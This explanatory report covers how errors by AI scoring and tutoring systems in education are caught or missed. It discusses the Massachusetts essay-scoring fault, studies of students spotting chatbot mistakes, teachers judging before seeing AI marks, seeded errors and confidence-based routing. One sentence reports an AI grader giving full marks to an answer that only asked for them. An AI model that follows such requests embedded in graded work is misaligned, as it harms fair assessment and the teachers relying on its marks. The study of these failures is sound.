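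In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell compared pupils' essays with their preliminary scores and saw that they didn't match. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and Assistant Superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge read three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

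The district reported the problem to the state during the annual period when schools can question preliminary results. Cognia, the testing contractor, investigated, and the state said the problem had been resolved by early August. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a "temporary technical issue" had affected about 1,400 essays in 145 districts, or 0.2% of some 750,000 essays. The state described this as one or two students per district on average, but the figures work out to nearly ten essays per district.

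Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* says that in grades 3 to 8, a machine gives the first score and trained readers provide a "read-behind" score on 10% of responses. A state spokesperson said the purpose was to compare the scores and look for discrepancies. If the 10% had been a random sample, it would have included about 140 of the essays with faulty scores. Readers should have disagreed sharply with at least some of those scores, as Crocker-Roberge did with the zero, yet it took a teacher to find the fault.

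The most likely explanation is that the sample wasn't random. Rhode Island gives the same tests as Massachusetts under licence, uses the same contractor, and pools its answers with that state's for scoring. Its technical report says people read the 10% of essays the engine scored with the least confidence, along with unusual ones. An essay that the engine scored wrongly but confidently because of a fault would have been left out of that group. The report says this system "yields no paired human–machine scores", so it gives no figure for how well the two agreed during the 2025 season. It doesn't confirm that Massachusetts chose its 10% in the same way, and Massachusetts's own description of comparing scores suggests otherwise.

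Even with a random sample, officials could have missed the fault if they looked only at averages. Suppose the faulty scores were three points too low. In a random sample of 75,000 essays, 140 such scores would lower the machine's average by less than 0.006 points, too little to notice. Somebody had to look at the individual essays with large gaps between human and machine scores and ask whether they had a common cause. Readers may have corrected some of the faulty scores one by one without anyone asking why. They may also have let some errors stand if they could see the machine's score, since "read-behind" in Rhode Island's report means a supervisor reviewing a score that a reader has already given. Or the fault may have damaged the scores after people had read the sample.

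Rhode Island's report also describes one way a good essay could get a zero. If an essay's text goes missing during processing, the system marks it as blank and doesn't send it to a person. This couldn't explain the two Lowell essays that were off by a point or two, and the phrase "technical issue" is too vague to show whether it explains the third.

The scoring engine seems to have been reasonably good. Before the 2025 tests, the contractor compared 20 scoring models with human readers. Half of the models agreed with a reader at least as well as two readers agreed with each other. In the weakest case, agreement was 0.80 between the model and a reader and 0.89 between two readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That gap was just within the permitted limit. But each comparison used only about 300 essays, and tests run before the season can't detect a fault that appears during it.

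Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score only 10% of essays might not be enough. How the essays are chosen probably matters more than how many are scored. A random 1% sample would have contained about 14 of the faulty essays, enough to reveal the problem if someone investigated every large gap between human and machine scores. Raising the share scored by people from 10% to 20% by adding more low-confidence essays might have revealed nothing.

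The state relied on a teacher who knew what the pupils could do and looked at their work during the summer. The previous year's window for reporting discrepancies was only six days long, from 7 to 12 August. Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, updated in November 2026, explains that from 2027 the state won't release individual responses from pupils in grades 3 to 5, so their teachers won't be able to make the same comparison. Those pupils will write shorter "extended responses" instead of essays. Machines will still help to score them, and people will check "a percentage", which the department doesn't specify.

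### What the rules require

British rules for teachers are stricter than the practice in these states. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the UK's largest exam boards, lets teachers use AI to help mark coursework that counts towards a qualification, but AI can't be the sole marker. A person must review all of the student's work, decide what mark it deserves, and take responsibility for that mark. Leaving 90% of essays to a machine would break this rule. However, a teacher could still look at the AI's suggested mark first, which would put them in much the same position as the Greek teachers. The rule would be much stronger if teachers had to record their own mark before seeing the AI's.

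The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk. Its overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the software's output correctly and override it. Schools and exam boards that use such software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

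The Act doesn't require a second person to score exams without seeing the first score, or set a minimum share of scoring errors that readers must catch. It is stricter when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, because at least two people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have required a similar check when a machine fails a student, but they let exam boards decide how many people read the essay and whether those readers see the machine's score first.

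## When do students stop checking?

A student who asks a chat tutor for help is usually the only person who reads its reply. In the most direct experiment, learners who used a chatbot to study a new topic missed most of its mistakes, largely because they saw no reason to look the answers up. When researchers asked students who knew the subject to judge whether solutions were right, the students caught nearly all the wrong ones. Most of this research covers only a session or two, so it can't show whether students who check carefully at the start of a school year still do so at the end.

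### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site like an online course. They were free to use the chatbot, an online textbook and web search as they wished. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it.

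Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability. A student who fails a problem because the tutor was wrong may well conclude that they are bad at statistics.

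Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the scores limit how many could have done so. If every learner the chatbot misled got the problem wrong, and everyone else did as well as the error-free group, then about 44% of learners were not misled (27.5 ÷ 63, using the middle of each range). That share would be smaller if some misled learners still got the problem right, so the chatbot probably misled more than half.

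The study was quasi-experimental, so the researchers couldn't rely on full random assignment to make the groups alike. But the groups would have to be very different to produce a gap this large. A bigger complication is that learners in the error group both received wrong help and went without correct help. A group with no chatbot would have shown how much of the damage came from each.

### Why learners didn't look it up

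Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works for a teacher, who knows the subject, but not for a beginner. For example, a student who thinks "median" means "average" will see nothing wrong with a reply that finds the median by adding up the numbers and dividing by how many there are.

Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Its fluent, confident replies made it seem competent. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to find information, reports a similar pattern. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right answer, while people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. These are correlations,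 so they don't show that lowering students' trust would make them check more.

Students' own accounts suggest that many rely on a feeling that an answer is wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they identify an AI's mistakes. In just over half of the usable comments, students described an impression, such as that the answer seemed illogical, too general or unsupported. In the rest, they described verifying the answer. About 70% of those comments involved an outside check, such as reading the professor's slides or running the code, and 30% involved going back to the same model, for instance by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. Only about a third of all the comments included a check that didn't depend on the student's impression or on the AI, and students probably describe good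 habits more often than they practise them.

Asking the same question again exposes an error only if the model changes its answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times. The model chose the same wrong option every time on two of the questions. A student who asked either question three times would have received the same wrong answer each time and become more confident in it.

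Among people using the statistics chatbot, non-native English speakers and those with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. People who knew less statistics, and women, had larger drops in their practice scores when they encountered errors. The groups may differ between the two measures because someone might distrust a reply enough to ignore it but not enough to report it. The study had only 177 participants, so these subgroup results need repeating before a school acts on them.

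Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests that instructors might withhold the chatbot until students have learned the basics, then let them use it to prepare for the test. By then, students would know enough to notice more errors. But they would not have the chatbot's help when they are most confused, which is when many of them want it.

### Students who know they are looking for mistakes

Deutsch and Oca also tested how well 38 engineering students could spot GPT-5.1's errors when that was their only task. The students had taken, or were taking, courses in mechanics or electromagnetism. Each student read GPT-5.1's answers to four physics questions, each with a brief rationale, and judged whether they were correct. Two of the four answers were wrong.

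The students could tell right answers from wrong ones, at least on these questions. They accepted only 7.9% of the wrong answers, though they also rejected 21.1% of the right ones. Their sensitivity, a signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 2.2, compared with about 0.4 for the tutors who judged GPT-4's verdicts on praise.

Their job was easier than that of Li's learners because they already knew some physics, half of the answers were wrong, and they had no problem of their own to finish. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Because there were only two wrong answers, the 7.9% could also have been quite different with other questions. Still, the experiment suggests that a student who could catch an error in a test may not look for one while doing homework.

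Students who used AI more often were less accurate in this test, but in the statistics study it was inexperienced users who reported fewer errors. Frequent use may teach students how chatbots behave without teaching them when to doubt an answer. Students who are weaker at physics may also use AI more. The sample of 38 is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

### Wrong feedback that didn't prevent learning

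Two other experiments found that students learned from an AI that made many mistakes. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four versions of a mathematics tutoring platform. Across twelve problems, three groups received AI feedback that contained errors every time, half of the time or never, and the fourth received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after.

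Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than learners who got none. They also spent more time on the problems, felt more confused and rated the feedback as less accurate. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder. As in the statistics study, prior knowledge helped. Learners who knew more mathematics were better at recognising wrong feedback.

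The group whose feedback was wrong half of the time is the most relevant to real tutors, but it made no statistically significant gains, unlike the groups whose feedback was always right or always wrong. Learners can work out fairly quickly that feedback isn't worth following if it is always wrong, but if half of it is right, they have to decide each time. The difference in significance doesn't prove that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong, since one group may have just missed the threshold and the other just passed it. But no school would choose a tutor that is always wrong, so that group's surprising gains are little reassurance about a tutor that is wrong occasionally.

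Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, told university physics students in advance that their AI "peer" could get up to 40% of questions wrong. After a pre-test, students in one group talked with the AI about each question they had missed, while a control group talked with it about the history of physics. Both groups scored about 51% on the pre-test. On a second test, the first group scored 73.2% and the control group 62.7%.

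Six physics graduate students then graded all 822 of the first group's conversations. The AI explained the key concept inaccurately in 11% of them. Yet students did about equally well on the matching question in the second test whether the AI's explanation had been clear, incomplete or wrong. Weijers and colleagues suggest that discussing and thinking about the concept mattered more than the explanation.

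The students weren't especially good at catching the errors. In 6% of conversations, they accepted a wrong explanation and appeared to learn the concept incorrectly. If all of these were among the 11%, students accepted a little over half of the wrong explanations, at least temporarily. It is unclear whether the warning helped, because every student received it.

The type of error probably explains much of the difference from Li's results. Weijers and colleagues gave the AI the correct answer to every question it discussed, so even a muddled explanation usually pointed towards the right option. The 40% in the warning came from a separate test in which the model had to answer the questions by itself. Li's chatbot gave learners false information about the topic they were practising, and a good argument for a wrong answer is more likely to mislead a student than a poor argument for the right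 one.

The experiments also had different comparison groups. Li's learners did worse than people who had an accurate chatbot. The learners in the other two studies did better than people who had no feedback or had talked about something else. The three results can all be right, because a flawed tutor could easily be better than nothing and much worse than an accurate one.

### Students who ignored correct advice

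Checking can also fail when a student rejects a correct answer. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 182 Johns Hopkins University students who used ChatGPT during short quizzes in mathematics, science, economics and public health. The data come from autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was fairly new to students. ChatGPT replaced the peers they normally worked with for the first half hour of a session. The researchers classified 315 conversations by whether ChatGPT's advice was correct and relevant, and whether the student followed it.

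| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Student ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 81 (38%) |
| Correct but didn't address the question | 47 | 2 (4%) | 45 (96%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 26 (46%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students didn't over-rely on ChatGPT. They point out that students ignored good advice and got the quiz question wrong in 46 conversations, but followed wrong advice and got it wrong in only 13. But ChatGPT gave good advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in only 56, so the two kinds of failure were almost equally common as shares, at 22% and 23%.

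Students followed good advice 62% of the time and wrong advice 54% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were good at recognising when a reply didn't address their question, but much worse at telling whether a relevant-looking reply was true.

Even so, the 54% is only a rough measure of over-reliance. GPT-4o assigned most of the labels, after agreeing with human experts on more than 85% of a small test set. Replies that contradicted themselves also counted as wrong. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave both −617.00 and −618.67 for the same calculation, and the second is right. A student who redid the calculation could have followed this "wrong" advice and reached the correct answer. This may help explain why 17 of the 30 students who followed wrong advice still got the question right.

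Even among the 131 students who followed good advice, only 65 answered correctly. One student asked ChatGPT for the formula relating heat to entropy and received the right one, which divides heat by temperature. But the student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they hadn't converted the temperature from Celsius to kelvins. Checking ChatGPT's reply against a textbook would have confirmed the formula but not caught this mistake.

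These students had more reason to ignore the AI than Li's learners did. They were already weeks into their courses, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that they trusted their usual human tutors more. Nearly half used ChatGPT for only one question. Students who have since grown used to chatbots may ignore good advice less often, but that wouldn't make them better at recognising bad advice.

### Shorter answers and standing disclaimers

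If learners accept wrong answers because the answers sound confident, a chatbot that sounds less confident might help. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot, making its replies shorter and making it always express uncertainty.

Learners caught more logical errors when replies were shorter, presumably because a bad step is easier to see with less text around it. But they didn't consult other resources any more often. Shorter replies would therefore do little to help learners catch a factual error, such as a wrong definition, which they can't detect by reading the reply more closely.

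Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Because it hedged every reply, learners couldn't use the hedging to identify the wrong ones and could only trust all of its replies less, including the correct ones. Some stopped relying on the chatbot without putting the same effort into learning another way. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful, provided learners found its hedging credible.

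A disclaimer at the end of each reply has a similar limitation. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 199 students in a Canadian university's database course. Students answered a difficult question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For a randomly chosen half, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its accuracy.

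The tutor often gave poor advice on this question, and students' answers got worse after they consulted it. They lost an average of 0.14 marks out of 1 without the disclaimer and 0.05 with it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the disclaimer looks promising but unproven. Overall, students became more confident in their answers even as their marks fell. Bo and colleagues also warn that disclaimers may lose their effect over time, which an experiment on a single assignment couldn't test.

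### More hints are not the same as more checking

A warning about AI mistakes changed pupils' behaviour in a Tokyo secondary school, but it may not have made them check more. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief) studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 practising systems of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. A randomly chosen group saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them to read it carefully.

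Pupils who saw the warning requested 45% more hints per problem-solving step than the others (1.09 compared with 0.75). The two groups' error rates and time per step didn't differ significantly. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the researchers couldn't compare how much the groups had learned.

The extra hints came from Maddox, so a pupil who doubted him and asked for one was consulting the same source again. A pupil could check a solution such as x = 2 and y = 3 without a hint by putting the numbers back into both equations, which takes a few seconds, but the log wouldn't record that as help-seeking. The researchers had also written all of Maddox's messages in advance, without errors, so a careful pupil had no mistakes to find.

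Hint counts were hard to interpret long before chatbots. Older tutoring systems often gave a series of increasingly specific hints that ended with the answer, and some students clicked straight through to it. Researchers call this help abuse. Nagashima and colleagues acknowledge that more requests for help don't necessarily mean more reflection. The warning may also have made pupils less sure of themselves, so they asked for help with steps they could have done alone. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a version of Maddox that sometimes gave wrong hints, and a record of whether warned pupils rejected more of the wrong ones.

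A longer lesson produced better evidence of critical reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, those pupils and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, but half of these questions left out information it needed.

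When pupils used an incomplete suggestion, those in the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Like the hints in Tokyo, follow-up questions go back to the same AI. But here the first reply was usually inadequate, and the workshop group also judged the replies' correctness more accurately. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed to begin with. They tested whether pupils noticed inadequate replies to vague questions, but didn't measure whether pupils checked facts against outside sources.

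### Does a teacher's approval make students check less?

Students may well check less when they know that a teacher has approved an answer, but none of these experiments tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving students the same AI answers, some with planted errors, and telling a random half that their teacher had reviewed the answers. They could then compare how many errors each group caught and how often they opened the textbook. The LearnLM trial doesn't provide this evidence, because its students couldn't tell supervised AI messages from a human tutor's.

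The closest evidence comes from the Canadian students' comments. Many trusted the database tutor because their instructor had approved it, and one wouldn't have trusted its output without the professor's guarantee. Another wanted an assurance that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". Bo and colleagues worry that students who think this way will put less effort into checking its answers. But every student in the experiment used the same approved tutor, so there was no comparison group without the approval.

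These students were also talking about approval of a tool, which is much weaker than approval of an answer. An instructor who chooses a chatbot and writes its instructions hasn't read the answers it will give students. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had configured, lists failures such as confirming a wrong derivative and grading against generic criteria instead of the attached rubric. A student who hears only that the teacher has "approved" the chatbot could easily assume someone has checked its answers.

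Borchers and colleagues cite a large study by Nazaretsky and others in which students rated the same feedback as less credible when they knew an AI had provided it. Adding a teacher's name might restore that credibility. In Li's statistics study, learners who trusted the chatbot more reported fewer of its errors. These findings indirectly suggest that a "teacher-reviewed" label would reduce checking.

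That inference is weak because people's ratings of a source don't reliably predict how closely they check it. The Greek teachers rated an AI grader's ability below a colleague's but left more of its harsh errors uncorrected. Students might likewise call AI feedback less credible and follow it anyway. If so, putting a teacher's name on the feedback would make little difference to whether they follow it.

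Teacher approval could reduce the number of unnoticed errors even if it stopped students from checking altogether. Suppose that students catch 15% of errors by themselves, as in the statistics study. If they stop checking because a teacher has approved the answers, fewer errors will get through as long as the teacher catches more than 15%. If the teacher approves everything unread, nobody catches any errors and the students are worse off. Either way, they lose practice at checking.

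## Which review arrangements keep people checking?

Reviewers tend to accept fewer wrong AI answers when they have to commit to their own judgement first, and deliberately planted errors can show whether they are still checking. Sending teachers only the cases the AI is unsure about saves more of their time, but they don't see the mistakes it makes confidently. Most of the evidence on reviewers' behaviour comes from veterinary radiologists, airport screeners, exam markers and paid online workers. The grading studies below reused marks and labels that people had already assigned, so they show where the AI was wrong but not whether a busy teacher would have corrected it.

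### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Teachers who write down their own score before seeing the AI's have a reason to question the AI when the two differ. If they see the AI's 5 first, they may not arrive at the 8 they would have given on their own. Writing down a score first is an example of what researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

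In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

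| What participants saw | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient across all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better. Across all the meals, the steps made almost no difference to the share of right answers. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who had a forcing step found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. The steps seem to have made people more sceptical of good and bad advice alike. All three worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

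Participants rated the systems with a forcing step as more complex, and they tended to like the more protective designs less. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Teachers may need less protection than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did their own kind of work than when online workers did unfamiliar tasks.

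Even experts can anchor on an AI's verdicts. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts alongside the image, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its verdicts from the start agreed 71% of the time, and those who judged first agreed 65% of the time. On findings that experts rarely dispute, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are only suggestive.

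Judging first took no more time on average, at 189 seconds per image compared with 191. But a radiologist has to study the X-ray either way. A teacher who would otherwise have glanced at a suggested mark has to read the whole essay, so a school could lose most of the time it hoped to save.

The radiologists who judged first then made little use of the AI, changing only 70 of 10,560 decisions. They kept their own view in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than either group. They also rated it less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A school could get more from this arrangement by automatically sending large disagreements to a second teacher, as exam programmes do, instead of relying on the first teacher to reconsider.

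Other prompts have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people who saw only part of the AI's explanation relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw none of it, but did worse than people who saw all of it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI made people more engaged but less trusting.

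None of these experiments tested teachers. Tutoria, the feedback tool used in Brazil, already works this way in part, because the teacher judges the student's answer before the AI drafts any feedback. Judging first suits grades better than chat messages, because a teacher who has read the work can enter a mark quickly, while a tutor who has already written a reply no longer needs the AI's draft.

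### Planting errors without harming students

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In a technique called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. This measures the catch rate and exposes screeners to threats more often, which should help them notice real ones.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. The software added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the button to report a threat, the system immediately revealed whether it was fake. If it was, the screener had to inspect the bag again without the fake, since a bag with a fake gun could also contain a real knife.

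Screeners who caught more fakes also caught more of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% better odds of passing such a test. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fakes, some of which look artificial. The share of fakes they caught rose over the four years to around 90% or more. They may have become better at the job or simply learned to recognise the fakes. Teachers would probably learn to recognise a fixed set of seeded errors too, so a school would have to keep writing new ones.

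English exam boards monitor human markers much as Rhode Island does. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that seeds, for which senior examiners agree on the right marks beforehand, typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work. In 2015, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark on 95% of 2.2 million physics seeds. Most boards still use seeds for on-screen marking, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), guidance from Ofqual, England's exam regulator.

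These seeds test people who mark from scratch. To test teachers who review AI marks, a school would attach a wrong AI mark to an answer whose correct mark it already knew. It could protect students in the same way as the exam boards, which give the student the agreed mark whatever the examiner enters.

Protecting students from seeded errors is harder in a live chat. If a tutor catches 80% of errors and the software sends whatever the tutor approves, 10 of every 50 seeded errors will reach students. To prevent this, the software would have to block any seeded answer the tutor approved, tell the tutor, and show the AI's real draft for review rather than send it unchecked. The student would wait a few seconds longer. A school that couldn't build this safeguard could place seeded errors in recordings of old chats, though tutors might concentrate harder if they knew that no student was waiting.

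### How many seeded errors are enough?

If a teacher's true catch rate is c and they see n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n). With a true catch rate of 80% and 50 seeded errors, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 11 percentage points, so the measured rate would usually fall between 69% and 91%.

The table shows how slowly precision improves. The last column assumes a teacher reviews 100 drafts a week, three of which are seeds.

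| Seeded errors | 95% margin if the true catch rate is 80% | Time to collect them from one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | 7 weeks |
| 50 | ±11 points | 17 weeks |
| 100 | ±8 points | 33 weeks |
| 250 | ±5 points | 83 weeks |

With 50 planted errors, a school could identify a teacher who catches only half of them, but couldn't tell which of two fairly careful teachers was better. If it planted 50 in autumn and another 50 in spring, a teacher's catch rate would have to fall by about 16 percentage points before the school could distinguish the change from chance. Pooling ten teachers' results would give the school a good estimate for the group within a few weeks.

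The airport data support similar caution about judging individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener were enough for a rough comparison of groups, as long as the fakes weren't too easy. They recommend a higher standard when a score has consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining. Meeting that standard took 159 to 324 fakes, depending on the half-year.

### Sending teachers the uncertain cases

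*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027) describes a grading system that accepts the AI's confident grades and sends the rest to the teacher. The AI estimates the probability of each possible grade, and its confidence is the probability of the grade it chooses. The researchers calibrate these estimates against answers that a teacher has graded, so that grades given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. The teacher can set how confident the AI must be for the system to accept its grade.

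In a test, the AI system graded 180 data mining exam answers that a teacher had already graded. For 12 of them, the AI's grade was wrong by two marks or more.

| Confidence needed to accept a grade | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors sent to the teacher | Large errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 8 | 4 |
| 0.50 (the standard setting) | 29 (16.1%) | 9 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 11 | 1 |

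At the standard setting, the teacher would have seen 16.1% of the answers and 75% of the large errors. With only 12 large errors, the true share could easily be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The 16.1% covers only the 180 answers used to test the AI. It leaves out most of the teacher's work, because the researchers used the teacher's grades for the exam's other 796 answers to train and calibrate the AI. The saving would be much greater in a course with thousands of answers.

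Routing could help teachers stay attentive. About two-thirds of the AI's grades on the 29 routed answers were wrong, compared with about a quarter of its grades overall, so teachers would have good reason to expect errors. But they would also see the AI's suggested grade and might anchor on it. Hiding that grade until teachers had entered their own would add little work, since they would have only 29 answers to read. The test replayed old grades, so it doesn't show how teachers would behave.

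The three large errors that the AI made confidently would go straight to students, and the teacher, having no reason to check them, would never learn of them. The AI was also overconfident across a whole new exam when the researchers calibrated it on earlier years' exams, so it would have sent too few answers to the teacher. In another test, a poorly adapted version gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was just a request for them.

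A blind second read of some accepted answers would help find such errors, but a small sample can miss them. If a teacher had re-marked 30 of the 151 accepted answers at random, the sample would have had a roughly even chance of including at least one of the three large errors.

*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that, for important exams, graders accept the AI's full marks and have people grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. This protects students from unfair deductions, but nobody would notice undeserved full marks.

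### When AI graders disagree

A school can also have several AI models mark the same work and send a person the answers on which the models disagree. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. The 20% of answers with the widest disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error. Sending those to a person would leave the AI-marked answers with an average error of 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% across all answers.

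The method worked because most of these questions had one right answer, so if one model gave full marks and another gave zero, at least one of them was wrong. Disagreement was a weaker sign of error on longer university exam questions. For graphs that students and AI models had produced with code, choosing the most disputed cases was no better than choosing at random, and for essays it was worse than random.

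Using disagreement between models to find the AI's marking errors failed for essays and graphs, but for different reasons. Human markers barely agreed on which essays were better, so there was no reliable standard for judging the AI's errors. They agreed well about the graphs, but the AI's errors there were small and had little to do with how much the models disagreed. For this kind of work, a teacher might as well re-mark a random sample, which would at least give a fair estimate of the error rate.

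Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that all the models share. All five gave full marks to 13 physics answers that human markers had given zero. One answer, about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, counted the weight of the water but left out the air pressing down on it. Giving the models the official solutions reduced these cases to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five marked as zero rose from 9 to 12, because the models rejected correct answers that didn't match the solution closely enough. An older AI wrote the answers in this part of the study, so real students' mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

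### Alerts that are usually wrong

Some students reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A student asked for (−8) − (−5) might work out that 8 − 5 is 3 and then make it negative because the question has negative numbers. The answer, −3, is correct, but the same method fails on (−5) − (−8). Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested whether AI could detect such cases among real students' answers on Eedi, the platform from the LearnLM trial.

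The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, detected 84% of the correct answers that hid a misconception and wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct answers with sound reasoning. Because only 1.6% of the answers hid a misconception, the researchers calculate that the model would raise about 4.3 false alarms for each true detection. In 1,000 answers, it would find about 13 of the 16 hidden misconceptions and raise about 58 false alarms.

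The number of false alarms per detection is high mostly because the problem is rare. If a share p of answers has the problem, and the model detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, it raises (1 − p)f ÷ (pd) false alarms for each detection. If 10% of answers had the problem instead of 1.6%, the same model would raise fewer than one false alarm per detection.

These alerts would still save a diligent teacher a lot of work, because the teacher would find one misconception for about every five alerts, compared with one for about every 63 answers read at random. But a teacher who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 81% of the time and would rarely learn about the other 19%, so dismissing them could easily become a habit. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms are a common reason for people to stop using automated aids, and *Who Does What?*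 mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Imran and Bulathwela tested only software, so their results don't show how soon teachers would stop reading the alerts.

Better questions could remove many of the alerts. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the hidden misconceptions. Replacing (−8) − (−5) with (−5) − (−8) would expose the faulty rule, because students who used it would get the answer wrong. The software could also ask the student a follow-up question before alerting the teacher.

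### Shorter sessions and easier corrections

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload caught slightly fewer threats after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster as the shift went on. A similar limit would be awkward for a school. Reviewing 400 drafts at 20 seconds each takes over two hours, or seven 20-minute sessions, and a live chat tutor would need a colleague to take over after 20 minutes.

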